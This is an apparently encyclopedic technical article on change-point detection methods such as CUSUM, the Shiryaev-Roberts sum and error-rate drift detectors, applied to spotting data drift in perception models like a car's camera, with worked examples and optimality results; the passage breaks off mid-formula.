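# Change-point detection for monitoring drift in learned perception systems

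## The monitoring problem: drift, alarms and delay

Change-point detection is the branch of statistics concerned with finding when the probability distribution of a sequence of observations changes. Offline methods search a finished record. Online methods process observations as they arrive and can raise an alarm after any of them, so they are suited to monitoring a system in operation. Factories have long used online methods for quality control. Engineers now also apply them to learned perception systems, which are trained models that turn sensor data (images, sound, laser range measurements from a lidar) into labels, positions, forecasts or scores. Such a model can be accurate on data that resemble its training data and quite inaccurate on other data, so its operators want to know when the incoming data have changed.

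Suppose a car's front camera records 30 frames per second and an object detector processes every frame. The detector is a neural network that draws boxes around vehicles and pedestrians and gives each box a confidence between 0 and 1. Half an hour into the drive, at frame 54,000, a lorry throws mud across the lens. The detector still produces boxes, many with confidence above 0.9, but it misses a cyclist behind the smear. Nobody on board is labelling the frames with the correct answers, so the detector's mistakes can't be counted.

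The frames form a stream, and frame 54,000 is the change point, the unknown time at which the stream's distribution changes. A monitor compares new frames with reference data, which here would be frames from earlier drives with a clean lens. The choice of reference data matters, because if they cover only dry days, the first rain is also a change point. Raw images are awkward to compare, since two ordinary street scenes can differ in almost every pixel. Designers therefore often use a frame's features (its embedding), the list of numbers by which the network represents the image internally. They usually then reduce the frame to a score, a single number such as the distance between its features and the average features of the reference frames.

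*TiledSoilingNet* (2020) describes severe performance losses from dirt on cars' external cameras and proposes a network that finds the soiled parts of an image so that the car can start a lens-cleaning system. Poor visibility causes similar problems. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, concerns Tesla's camera-only driver-assistance system, which includes software meant to detect degraded camera performance and warn the driver. NHTSA identified nine incidents, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the software missed conditions such as glare or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla estimated that a later update might have affected three of the nine incidents. NHTSA has moved the case to a further stage of analysis but has not yet found a defect, and its summary does not describe the algorithm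 behind the warnings.

### What can change

Drift is any lasting change in the distribution of the input $X$, or in how $X$ relates to the correct answer $Y$. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) gives the usual definitions, which compare the distributions before and after the change.

In covariate shift, $P(X)$ changes and $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same. The images look different, but any given image still has the same correct answer. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists among the causes blurred cameras, heavier rain or fog than the designers anticipated, and cars shipped to a country with different roads. The muddy lens is an imperfect example of covariate shift, because a grey patch that used to mean empty road may now hide a cyclist, in which case $P(Y \mid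 X)$ has changed too.

In prior probability shift, the class frequencies $P(Y)$ change while $P(X \mid Y)$ stays the same. For example, the car starts driving past a school and meets more children, but they look much the same as children did before. The best answer for a given image can still change, because a shape that fits a child and a bollard equally well is more likely to be a child when the car is near a school.

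Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and their correct labels. If the car's maker reclassifies people on electric scooters from pedestrians to cyclists, the correct labels for the same images change. In the pure case, where $P(X)$ stays the same, no monitor without labels can detect the change, however long it runs. The network's features and outputs are fixed functions of the inputs, so their distributions stay the same too.

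Prior probability shift is also called label shift, target shift and global drift. *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance* (Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues, 2020) repeats an earlier complaint that the literature defines the types of drift inconsistently. A deeper difficulty is that, under the assumptions of *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), the data alone cannot distinguish a shift in class frequencies from a covariate shift. For example, having more children on the road also changes the distribution of images. An alarm from an unlabelled stream therefore shows that something has changed, but someone has to investigate to find out what it was.

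Changes also differ in speed. Mud can cover a camera lens between one frame and the next, whereas scratches and dust build up over months. The change point in gradual drift is its onset, when there is almost nothing to detect, so a long delay from that point doesn't necessarily mean the detector is poor. Some changes reverse. If a car spends 20 seconds in a tunnel, its camera records 600 dark frames before the images return to normal. Whether this counts as a lasting change depends on what the operator wants the alarm for.

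### Where to take the measurements

Two surveys, *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (2021) and *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024), sort monitors by whether they use the model's inputs, internal activations or outputs. For a camera, these are pixels, features and predictions. Monitors can also use the model's errors, the only one of the four signals that requires correct labels during operation.

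Pixel measurements need no access to the network. Ferreira and colleagues cite signal-processing methods that find water droplets on driving images. They judge such methods good at catching sensor defects and changes in light or weather, but poor at catching new kinds of object. Simple pixel statistics can also miss much larger differences. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control*, Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues (2024) tried the mean, spread and shape of the brightness distribution, plus local texture, and could not reliably tell chest X-rays from other medical images. Pixel measurements also do not show which changes the network tolerates.

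Features carry some of that information, but a network has many layers and, according to Ferreira and colleagues, the field has no settled guidance on which to use. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, show how much the choice matters. They corrupted photographs with blur, noise and similar damage at five levels of severity, and measured how often a degraded image got a more abnormal score than a clean one. Guessing gives 50%. General-purpose scores on an object detector's features reached 63% to 66% at the mildest level and 75% to 86% at the most severe. A small added network trained specifically to recognise degradation reached 89% and 97% on the same detector. Its target is narrower, because they trained it on image damage and not on unfamiliar objects or places, and it separated real snow, fog and rain less well than artificial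 corruption.

Output monitoring is the easiest to install. It tracks the model's confidence, the number of boxes per frame or the mix of predicted classes. Ackerman and colleagues monitor a classifier's confidence in its top answer because it is a single number for any kind of input, and they accept that they will probably miss changes that don't affect the model's performance. That could even be an advantage, since the operator gets fewer alarms about harmless changes. But confidence can stay high when accuracy falls. In Becker and colleagues' experiments, the best confidence-based score reached only 53% at the mildest level of damage and 78% at the worst. Badly degraded frames may also produce no boxes at all, which is the same output the model would give for an empty road.

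How far confidence drops depends on the kind of change and on the network. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) compares visible corruption with unfamiliar subtypes of known classes, such as a new breed of dog. When both reduced accuracy by the same amount, confidence fell by 17.3 points under corruption and by 9.9 points under the unfamiliar subtypes. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), detectors from the fast YOLO family kept their confidence closer to their actual rate of correct detections in bad weather than two-stage and transformer-based detectors did. Output monitoring ought to work better on the YOLO detectors, though the comparison did not test that.

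Errors are the most direct measurement, and they can reveal concept shift. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) formally defines the aim as testing whether the model's expected loss has risen too far above its level under normal conditions. But an hour of driving produces 108,000 frames, too many to label by hand. Errors can also come too late. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bolt that loosens slowly, holds, and then falls out. No failure is recorded until the bolt falls out, but measuring the inputs could have detected the loosening earlier. However, inputs can also change without doing any harm, a problem that has its own literature.

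### One odd image or a changed stream

An outlier detector tests whether a single image is unusual, while a change-point detector tests whether the distribution of a stream of images has changed. People perhaps confuse the two because both can use the same score. One strange frame may be a rare event under the old distribution, and Luo and colleagues argue that a claim about a distribution needs several samples. They do not offer their detector as a trigger for emergency action on a sudden odd event. An overturned truck ahead, for example, calls for immediate braking even if the distribution has not changed.

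Some changes can't be detected from any single image. Zamzmi and colleagues, most of them at the US Food and Drug Administration, simulated a hospital model that receives 100 images a day, nearly all of them the intended chest X-rays. When the share of other images rose from 0–1% to 3–5%, their monitor detected the increase within two days.

Suppose a system receives 100 images a day, the share of odd images rises from 1% to 4%, and an outlier detector recognises every odd image. A single detection doesn't show that the rate has changed, because odd images also appeared before the change and 96% of images are still ordinary after it. Counting detections over time does reveal the change. At the old rate, a day with four or more odd images occurs about once in eight weeks, while at the new rate more than half of all days have that many. Over ten days, the expected count rises from 10 to 40,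 while chance variation at the old rate is only about 3 either way.

In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) tried both approaches on aerial photographs. They trained a classifier on one collection and ran it on another, where its accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4%. Six outlier methods separated the two collections only moderately. With thresholds low enough to catch 95% of the new images, they also flagged between 83% and 88% of the familiar ones. Tests on windows of 16, 32 or 64 images generally did better as the window grew, and one test detected the shift consistently even with 16 images. However, the published detection rate counts only windows from the new collection, so it does not measure how often the same tests would raise false alarms.

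### False alarms against delay

A false alarm is an alarm raised when no change has occurred. The average run length is the mean number of observations until an alarm when nothing has changed, so longer is better. Detection delay is the number of observations, or the time, between the change and the alarm. (Some methods limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, which is a stricter promise than a long average run.)

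Whether an average run length is acceptable depends on how fast observations arrive. Ackerman and colleagues contrast a detector that gives a false alarm once per 100 observations with a stricter one that gives one per 5,000. At a hospital with 100 images a day, the stricter detector gives a false alarm every 50 days, which staff could tolerate. On a camera at 30 frames per second, it gives one every 2.8 minutes. If a driver would tolerate one every ten hours, the detector needs an average run length of about a million frames.

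The simplest detector raises an alarm at the first frame whose score exceeds a threshold. Suppose the scores are independent from frame to frame and follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and that a light smear on the lens raises their mean from 0 to 1. The average number of frames until an alarm is then one divided by the probability that a score exceeds the threshold, calculated separately for the clean and smeared lens.

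| Threshold | Average run length, clean lens | Average delay, light smear |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44 frames (1.5 seconds) | 6 frames (0.2 seconds) |
| 3 | 741 frames (25 seconds) | 44 frames (1.5 seconds) |
| 4 | 31,600 frames (17.5 minutes) | 741 frames (25 seconds) |
| 5 | 3.5 million frames (32 hours) | 31,600 frames (17.5 minutes) |

None of the thresholds in the table works well, because raising the threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. A threshold of 2 triggers false alarms almost continuously, while with a threshold of 5 the car drives with a dirty lens for more than 15 minutes before the alarm.

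Averaging scores over several frames improves the trade-off between false alarms and delay. With blocks of 25 frames, the standard deviation of the average drops to 0.2. An alarm at a block average above 1 then has an average run length of about a month of continuous driving, and it catches the light smear after two blocks on average, or 1.7 seconds. A longer block still means fewer errors but a longer wait. When heavy mud raises the score by 5, waiting for a block to fill wastes time, because the single-frame threshold of 5 would have caught the change in only two frames. In slower streams, the wait makes up most of the delay. A window of 64 images takes about two seconds to fill on the camera and most of a day in the hospital. Almansour and Tonguz exclude this waiting time from their speed measurements because it depends on the application.

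The calculation also overstates how well the block method performs. Frames a thirtieth of a second apart are nearly identical, so the average of 25 scores varies more than it would if the scores were independent, and false alarms come more often than once a month. The method also requires choosing the block length before knowing how large the change will be. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up evidence frame by frame instead of using a fixed block.

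## The cumulative-sum test and its optimality, 1954 to 1986

Walter Shewhart, an American statistician, introduced control charts to factories in the 1920s. An inspector measures a sample of $N$ items and investigates when their average is too far from its normal value. The usual limit is three standard deviations of the average, $3\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, hence the name three-sigma chart. If single measurements follow a bell curve, such a chart gives a false alarm about once in 370 checks. The two simple monitors for the muddy camera are also Shewhart charts, with $N=1$ for the single-frame threshold and $N=25$ for the 25-frame block, although they detect only increases.

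A Shewhart chart uses only the current sample, which Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) describe as a loss of information in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*. A three-sigma chart would not signal after ten frames in a row, each two standard deviations above normal, though with a clean lens such a run has a probability below one in a million billion. The loss matters most when the change is small. Basseville and Nikiforov (1993), in *Detection of Abrupt Changes*, consider small changes the main problem in most applications. They give the example of a slight sensor fault in an aircraft's navigation system, which can build up into a serious error in the estimated position.

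### From Wald's test to Page's

In the 1940s Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test, which chooses between two hypotheses without fixing the sample size in advance. Suppose the camera's scores have probability density $f_0$ when the lens is clean and $f_1$ when it is smeared. The likelihood ratio $f_1(x)/f_0(x)$ is how probable a score $x$ is with a smeared lens, divided by how probable it is with a clean one. Wald's test adds up the logarithms of these ratios. It stops in favour of $f_1$ when the total reaches an upper limit and in favour of $f_0$ when the total falls to a lower limit, so it tends to end sooner when the evidence is clear.

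Wald's test assumes that all the observations come from one distribution, so it does not suit a stream that changes partway through. Removing the lower limit and letting the total run on delays detection. Suppose each clean frame lowers the total by 0.5 on average and each smeared frame raises it by 0.5. When the mud arrives at frame 54,000, the total is near −27,000, and it takes another half hour of smeared frames to bring it back to zero.

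In 1954 Ewan Page, at the University of Cambridge, proposed restarting Wald's test every time it ends in favour of no change. The chapter *Change Detection Algorithms* in Basseville and Nikiforov's book has an example in which four rounds end at observations 5, 12, 24 and 30. The first three end at the lower limit, so the test restarts, and the fourth ends at the upper limit and raises the alarm. Page suggested on intuitive grounds that the lower limit should be zero, and later proofs confirmed this. The whole procedure then reduces to one line:

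$$W_t = \max\bigl(0,\; W_{t-1} + \ell(x_t)\bigr), \qquad \ell(x) = \log\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}, \qquad W_0 = 0.$$

The CUSUM test raises an alarm at the first frame where $W_t$ reaches a threshold $b$. It needs to store only one number, however long the stream has run.

For each possible change point $k$, the sum of the log-likelihood ratios from frame $k$ to the present measures how strongly the data support a change at $k$. $W_t$ also equals the largest of these sums, or zero if all of them are negative. CUSUM therefore compares every possible change point at once, and after an alarm, the frame following the last zero is the best-supported estimate of when the change happened.

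### Why the sum falls before a change and rises after it

Take the light smear again, with independent scores that follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and a mean that rises from 0 to $\delta$. The log-likelihood ratio is then

$$\ell(x) = \delta\left(x - \frac{\delta}{2}\right).$$

For $\delta = 1$, a score of 0.5, halfway between the two means, adds nothing to the sum. A score of 1.5 adds 1, and a score of 0 subtracts 0.5. With a clean lens, the average score is 0, so each frame subtracts 0.5 on average, and the reset keeps the sum close to zero. With a smeared lens, the average score is 1, so each frame adds 0.5 on average, and the sum rises to the threshold.

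The same thing happens with any two different distributions. The average gain per frame after the change is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of $f_1$ from $f_0$:

$$D(f_1\|f_0) = \int f_1(x)\,\log\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}\,dx.$$

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The average change per frame before the change point is $-D(f_0\|f_1)$, which is negative for the same reason. For the bell curve with a shifted mean, both divergences equal $\delta^2/2$. The divergence depends on how much the distributions overlap, so a shift of 1 produces a much smaller divergence if the scores vary more from frame to frame.

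Factories generally use a simpler form of the test. Dividing the sum by $\delta$ gives

$$C_t = \max\bigl(0,\; C_{t-1} + z_t - k\bigr),$$

where $z_t$ is the number of standard deviations by which the observation exceeds its normal mean. The allowance $k$ is half the shift that the engineer wants to detect, and the alarm comes when $C_t$ passes a limit $h$, equal to $b/\delta$. A second sum with the sign of $z_t$ reversed detects decreases.

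*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control, works through 15 simulated measurements with a normal mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. After the seventh measurement the mean rises to about 56.5. No measurement exceeds the three-sigma limit of 65. A CUSUM with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$ raises an alarm at the twelfth measurement, the fifth after the change.

| Measurement | Value | Standard deviations above normal | Sum |
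|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 52.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 59.8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 59.5 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 59.3 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 55.7 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 57.2 | 1.43 | 5.91 |

In this example, the estimated change point is six measurements too early. The sum was last at zero at the first measurement, so the rule puts the change at the second. Small positive sums are common before a change, so an operator who uses the estimate to decide which recorded frames to discard should allow for this error.

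### How the threshold sets false alarms and delay

Page introduced the average run length to measure the costs of false alarms and delayed action. A short run length when quality is satisfactory means more spending on false alarms, while a long one when quality is poor means more scrap is produced before anyone acts.

If nothing has changed, the average run length before a false alarm is at least $e^b$ frames. Each likelihood ratio then has an average of 1, because $\int f_0 \cdot (f_1/f_0) = \int f_1 = 1$. If we start at 1 and multiply by each new independent ratio, the expected next value of the product always equals its current value. A positive quantity with these properties has a probability of at most $e^{-b}$ of ever reaching $e^b$. The sum is the logarithm of this product, restarted at each reset, so it has at most this chance of reaching $b$ between one reset and the next. A false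 alarm therefore takes at least $e^b$ such rounds on average, and each round lasts at least one frame.

After the change, the sum rises by $D(f_1\|f_0)$ per frame on average, so it takes about $b/D(f_1\|f_0)$ frames to reach the threshold. Setting $b$ to the logarithm of the required average run length gives

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\log(\text{average run length})}{D(f_1\|f_0)}.$$

Suppose an operator accepts one false alarm per day of continuous driving. At 30 frames per second, a day has 2,592,000 frames, so $b = \log 2{,}592{,}000 \approx 14.8$. A one-sigma shift has a divergence of 0.5, so the delay is about 30 frames, or one second. A half-sigma shift has a divergence of 0.125, so the delay is about 118 frames, or four seconds. The table repeats the calculation for other requirements.

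| Average run length | Threshold $b$ | Delay, shift of 1σ | Delay, shift of 0.5σ | Delay, shift of 0.25σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 11.6 | 23 frames | 93 frames | 371 frames |
| One day | 14.8 | 30 frames | 118 frames | 473 frames |
| One year | 20.7 | 41 frames | 165 frames | 661 frames |

Reducing false alarms from one an hour to one a year, a factor of 8,760, lengthens the delay by only 78%, so an operator with too many false alarms can raise the threshold. Halving the size of the shift, however, quadruples the delay. For slow detection of small shifts, the better remedy is a score that separates clean frames from smeared ones more clearly. Doubling the separation shortens the delay far more than any adjustment of $b$.

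Raising the single-frame threshold from 4 to 5 sigma reduces false alarms 110-fold but makes the delay in detecting a one-sigma shift about 43 times longer. A CUSUM achieves the same reduction with about nine extra frames of delay.

### Lorden's criterion and Moustakides's proof

To prove that a detector is the best possible, one first has to choose a measure of delay, and the delay depends on where the statistic stands when the change happens. If chance has already pushed the sum close to the threshold, the alarm comes quickly. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, treated the problem as one of optimal stopping, with quality control as the main motive. His measure takes the worst case over both the change point and everything observed before it. If $\tau$ is the time of the alarm and the change happens at $n$, the measure is

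$$\sup_{n \ge 1}\; \operatorname{ess\,sup}\; \mathbb{E}_n\bigl[(\tau - n)^+ \mid X_1, \dots, X_{n-1}\bigr].$$

The expectation is the average delay given the history. The inner supremum is the worst case over histories (ignoring those of probability zero), and the outer one is the worst case over change points. The goal is to minimise this quantity among all detectors whose average run length is at least a required minimum.

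For CUSUM, the worst history is one that leaves the sum at zero just before the change, because the reset keeps the sum from going any lower. The worst-case delay is therefore the average delay of a newly started CUSUM, which makes the criterion easy to evaluate.

Lorden proved that CUSUM is asymptotically optimal. As the required average run length grows, the ratio of its worst-case delay to the smallest achievable delay approaches 1. The leading term of this delay is $\log(\text{average run length})/D(f_1\|f_0)$, and no detector can improve on it.

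An asymptotic result does not rule out a detector that is a few frames faster at a realistic false-alarm rate. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that Page's test is exactly optimal under Lorden's criterion, meaning that no other detector with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case delay. Xie and colleagues point out that the exact result holds for a slight variant, which resets a negative sum to zero before adding the next observation instead of after. With a positive threshold, the two versions raise their alarms at the same frame.

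Some statisticians consider Lorden's criterion too pessimistic. Pollak (1985), in *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution*, kept the worst change point but averaged the delay over the histories that had not yet caused an alarm. CUSUM has the same delay by either measure, because its worst change point is the first observation, when the sum is zero. It is still asymptotically optimal by Pollak's measure, but some other detectors come closer to the optimum.

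Shewhart's chart is also optimal in a different sense, because among detectors with a given false-alarm rate it has the highest probability of raising the alarm on the first observation after the change. That suits a fault that has to trigger a response at once or not at all. A short average delay is a better aim for a lasting fault, such as a smear that stays on the lens for the rest of the drive.

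### More accurate run lengths

The bound $e^b$ is safe but loose. David Siegmund derived a much closer approximation, published in 1985. For bell-curve observations with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation 1, write $\Delta = \mu - k$ for the average movement of the sum per observation. Then

$$\text{run length} \approx \frac{e^{-2\Delta(h+1.166)} + 2\Delta(h+1.166) - 1}{2\Delta^2},$$

and when $\Delta = 0$ it becomes $(h+1.166)^2$. The 1.166 corrects for the fact that the sum moves in jumps, so it usually ends somewhat beyond a limit and not exactly on it. The same formula gives the average run length when nothing has changed and the delay when something has.

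With $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, an unchanged stream has $\Delta = -0.5$, and the formula gives

$$\frac{e^{6.166} - 6.166 - 1}{0.5} \approx 938.$$

After a one-sigma shift, $\Delta = 0.5$ and Siegmund's formula gives a run length of 10.3. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives more exact, numerically calculated run lengths for a two-sided CUSUM, 465.44 without a change and 10.38 after the shift. Running two sums doubles the rate of false alarms, so a one-sided CUSUM has a run length of about 931 without a change. Siegmund's formula is within 1% of both 931 and 10.38.

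The bound gives only $e^5 \approx 148$ for the same case, less than a sixth of the true figure. The threshold of 14.8 in the camera example is therefore higher than necessary and produces a false alarm about every six days instead of every day. Siegmund's formula gives a threshold of 12.9 for one false alarm a day with a one-sigma shift, which reduces the delay from 30 frames to 26. For a half-sigma shift, the delay falls from 118 frames to about 94.

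A single-frame threshold with one false alarm a day would have to be set at 4.94 standard deviations. It would catch the one-sigma smear in about 24,800 frames, or almost 14 minutes, compared with less than one second. The 25-frame blocks catch the smear in about 50 frames. A CUSUM with the same run length as the blocks, about a month, catches it in about 33 frames and heavy mud in about four.

A single simulated stream can be misleading about these delays. Xie and colleagues illustrate CUSUM with a mean that shifts by only a tenth of a standard deviation. With $b = 2$ the alarm comes 60 observations after the change, while with $b = 1$ the same data produce a false alarm at observation 112. For $b = 2$, Siegmund's formula gives an average delay of about 250 observations if the sum is zero when the change occurs, so the delay of 60 was lucky. The formula also gives an average run length of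 only about 1,000 observations before a false alarm, which would be 35 seconds on the camera.

### CUSUM against the three-sigma chart

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares a three-sigma chart with a two-sided CUSUM and an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA). An EWMA is a running average that gives less weight to older observations, and here each new observation gets a weight of 0.2.

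| Shift in mean | Three-sigma chart | CUSUM ($k=0.5$, $h=5$) | EWMA (weight 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 370.40 | 465.44 | 465.48 |
| 0.5σ | 155.22 | 38.00 | 40.36 |
| 1σ | 43.89 | 10.38 | 10.36 |
| 2σ | 6.30 | 4.01 | 3.71 |
| 3σ | 2.00 | 2.57 | 2.36 |

Each entry is the average number of observations until an alarm. CUSUM is about four times as fast as the three-sigma chart for the two smallest shifts, even though it gives fewer false alarms. The three-sigma chart is slightly faster for shifts of three standard deviations or more. Factories often run both, and a camera monitor could do the same, with a high single-frame threshold for sudden heavy mud and a CUSUM for light smears.

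The EWMA's delays are close to CUSUM's throughout the table, and slightly shorter for shifts of two and three standard deviations. This is consistent with Moustakides's theorem, because the table measures delay from a fresh start. In operation, an EWMA may be well below normal when an upward shift begins, and it then takes longer to signal. CUSUM's reset limits this extra delay, which Lorden's criterion includes. Still, using past observations at all matters more than the choice between the two methods, and the comparison suggests that an engineer who already runs an EWMA has little to gain from switching.

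A fault is more likely than usual just after a repair, since the repair may have failed. James Lucas and Ronald Crosier proposed in 1982 starting the sum at $h/2$ instead of zero after a repair. In the example with $h = 5$, this head start reduces the delay for a one-sigma shift from 10.4 observations to 6.35, while the average run length falls only from 465 to 430. It would suit a car that has just washed its lens, since some dirt may remain.

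### When the size of the shift is unknown

CUSUM is optimal only for the shift it was designed to detect. *Change Detection Algorithms* lists three ways to choose that shift: the smallest that matters, the most likely, or the one that would do the most harm if missed. Siegmund's formula shows how much a wrong choice delays detection. Every CUSUM in this table gives one false alarm a day on the camera.

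| CUSUM designed for | Delay, actual shift 0.25σ | Delay, actual shift 0.5σ | Delay, actual shift 1σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 9,040 frames (5 minutes) | 198 frames (6.6 seconds) | 26 frames (0.9 seconds) |
| 0.5σ | 644 frames (21 seconds) | 94 frames (3.1 seconds) | 33 frames (1.1 seconds) |
| 0.25σ | 330 frames (11 seconds) | 117 frames (3.9 seconds) | 51 frames (1.7 seconds) |

Overestimating the shift can greatly delay detection. A CUSUM designed for a shift of one sigma has an allowance of 0.5 sigma, so after a shift of 0.25 sigma the sum still drifts downward, and only a chance run of high scores will trigger an alarm. Underestimating the shift does fairly little harm, so a designer who doesn't know what to expect should lean towards the smallest shift that matters.

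The generalized likelihood ratio test avoids the choice. For every possible change point, it estimates the shift that fits the later data best and uses the likelihood ratio for that shift. For a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and a normal mean of 0, the statistic is

$$G_t = \max_{1 \le k \le t} \frac{\left(\sum_{i=k}^{t} x_i\right)^2}{2\,(t-k+1)},$$

and the alarm comes when $G_t$ passes a threshold. Squaring the sum makes the test sensitive to shifts in either direction. The threshold has to be higher than CUSUM's for the same average run length, since the extra freedom in fitting also makes it easier to fit chance patterns.

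The drawback is computation. CUSUM needs to store only its current value, whereas the best-fitting shift for an old change point changes as new data arrive. By frame 54,000, there are 54,000 possible change points to compare. The usual remedy is to search only a recent window, and Xie and colleagues report that the windowed test can still be asymptotically optimal if the window's length suits the false-alarm rate. A related method, which replaces the best-fitting shift with a weighted average over all plausible shifts, has the same problem.

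If covering a short list of shifts is enough, running one CUSUM for each shift solves the problem with little computation. Suppose the camera runs the three CUSUMs from the table together, and each gives one false alarm every three days so that the total is at most one a day. Each threshold $b$ must then rise by $\log 3 \approx 1.1$. The delays become at most about 28, 102 and 365 frames for shifts of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 sigma, which is within 11% of the best CUSUM's delay for each shift.

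### Prior probabilities for the change point

Lorden's approach makes no assumption about when the change will occur. Albert Shiryaev had earlier solved a version of the problem in which the change point is random. Until the change occurs in his model, each new observation has the same small probability $\rho$ of being the first after it, so the change point has a geometric distribution. Karunamuni and Zhang summarise his solution in *Empirical Bayes Detection of a Change in Distribution*. It raises the alarm as soon as the probability that the change has already happened passes a fixed level.

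Bayes' rule updates this probability in two steps. If $p_t$ is the probability after frame $t$, the chance of a change at the next frame first raises it to $\tilde p = p_t + (1-p_t)\rho$. The next score then gives

$$p_{t+1} = \frac{\tilde p\, e^{\ell(x_{t+1})}}{\tilde p\, e^{\ell(x_{t+1})} + 1 - \tilde p}.$$

Shiryaev's rule has the shortest average delay of all detectors with the same probability of raising the alarm before the change. An alarm level of 0.99 keeps that probability at or below 1% if the model is right.

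This is a different guarantee from an average run length, and often a more useful one. Suppose a lens gets dirty once in 100 hours of driving on average. A CUSUM with one false alarm per 24 hours of driving would then produce about four false alarms for every real one, and drivers would soon learn to ignore it. To keep the chance of a false alarm before the change at 1%, the detector needs an average run length of about 10,000 hours. Because delay grows only with the logarithm of the average run length, this raises CUSUM's delay for a one-sigma smear from 26 frames to about 38.

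Shiryaev's method needs a value for $\rho$. In a simulated example in *Change Detection Algorithms*, where the true value is 0.05, a setting of 0.001 is still acceptable but 0.9 is not. The method therefore tolerates a large underestimate of $\rho$, though one example is weak evidence for how far that holds.

If $\rho$ shrinks towards zero, Shiryaev's statistic (in a suitably rescaled form) becomes the Shiryaev-Roberts sum, which needs no prior:

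$$R_t = (1 + R_{t-1})\,e^{\ell(x_t)}, \qquad R_0 = 0.$$

The statistic $R_t$ adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible change points, whereas CUSUM uses only the best-supported one. With no change, the average of $R_t$ is exactly $t$, because each new frame raises this average by one. An alarm threshold of $B$ therefore gives an average run length of at least $B$ frames, so the threshold for one false alarm a day is at most 2,592,000.

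The Shiryaev-Roberts sum is also asymptotically optimal under Lorden's criterion. By Pollak's measure, its delay stays within a constant of the minimum. Pollak improved on it by starting the sum from a random value instead of zero, which makes the gap to the minimum vanish as false alarms become rarer. In practice, the choice between CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts makes little difference. In 1985, Pollak and Siegmund found them almost indistinguishable when the actual shift matched the one they were designed to detect.

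### What the optimality assumes

Moustakides's theorem requires independent observations, known distributions $f_0$ and $f_1$, and an abrupt, lasting change, so that every later observation comes from $f_1$. None of these conditions holds exactly for a car's camera. Successive frames resemble each other, dirt may build up over weeks, and a change caused by entering a tunnel may end before the alarm.

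The theory can handle dependent observations if the designer knows the form of the dependence. The likelihood ratio then uses the density of each observation given all the earlier ones. Under some technical conditions, the delay is again the logarithm of the average run length divided by a constant, the long-run average gain per observation after the change. But a conditional density for video is much harder to write down than a bell curve, and feeding dependent frames to an ordinary CUSUM makes its false-alarm rate unreliable.

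Unknown distributions are the more basic obstacle. The generalized likelihood ratio test can handle an unknown $f_1$ only within a chosen family, such as bell curves with different means, and it still requires a known $f_0$. In *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution*, Mei (2006) reversed the usual problem by fixing the required delay for one given distribution after the change and seeking to make false alarms as rare as possible over a range of distributions before it. This too assumes that the designer can describe the fault in advance. The maker of a driving camera can collect millions of clean frames to estimate $f_0$, but usually has few or no examples of the changes that will matter on the road.

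## Detectors for streams with unknown distributions, 2004 to 2026

CUSUM adds up log-likelihood ratios, so it needs the distribution of the data both before and after the change. Since 2004, researchers have tried several ways to detect changes when these distributions are unknown. Some detectors track the model's error rate, some compare new data with stored examples of normal data, and others use neural networks to learn the distributions or to reduce images to simpler representations.

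### Following the error rate

An error rate is a single number, however complicated the inputs are. Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004) considered a model that classifies each example and then receives the correct label. While the distribution stays the same, the error rate should fall or level off as the model learns, so a clear rise points to a change. Their Drift Detection Method computes the error rate $p_i$ over the first $i$ examples and its standard deviation $s_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)/i}$. It remembers the values $p_{\min}$ and $s_{\min}$ from the moment when $p_i + s_i$ was lowest, and it has two limits:

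$$\text{warning: } p_i + s_i \ge p_{\min} + 2s_{\min}, \qquad \text{drift: } p_i + s_i \ge p_{\min} + 3s_{\min}.$$

At the warning level the system starts storing examples, and at the drift level it trains a new model on them.

Suppose an object detector makes a mistake in 5% of frames, and mud on the lens raises this to 15%. If errors occur at exactly these rates and the mud arrives after 1,000 labelled frames, the method reaches its drift level about 156 frames later. If the mud arrives after 54,000 labelled frames, the method takes about 1,030 frames, because the new errors have to shift an average that includes half an hour of good performance.

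The Page-Hinkley test avoids most of this slowdown. It is a CUSUM that uses the running average $\bar{x}_t$ of the observations in place of a known mean:

$$m_t = \max(0,\; m_{t-1} + x_t - \bar{x}_t - a),$$

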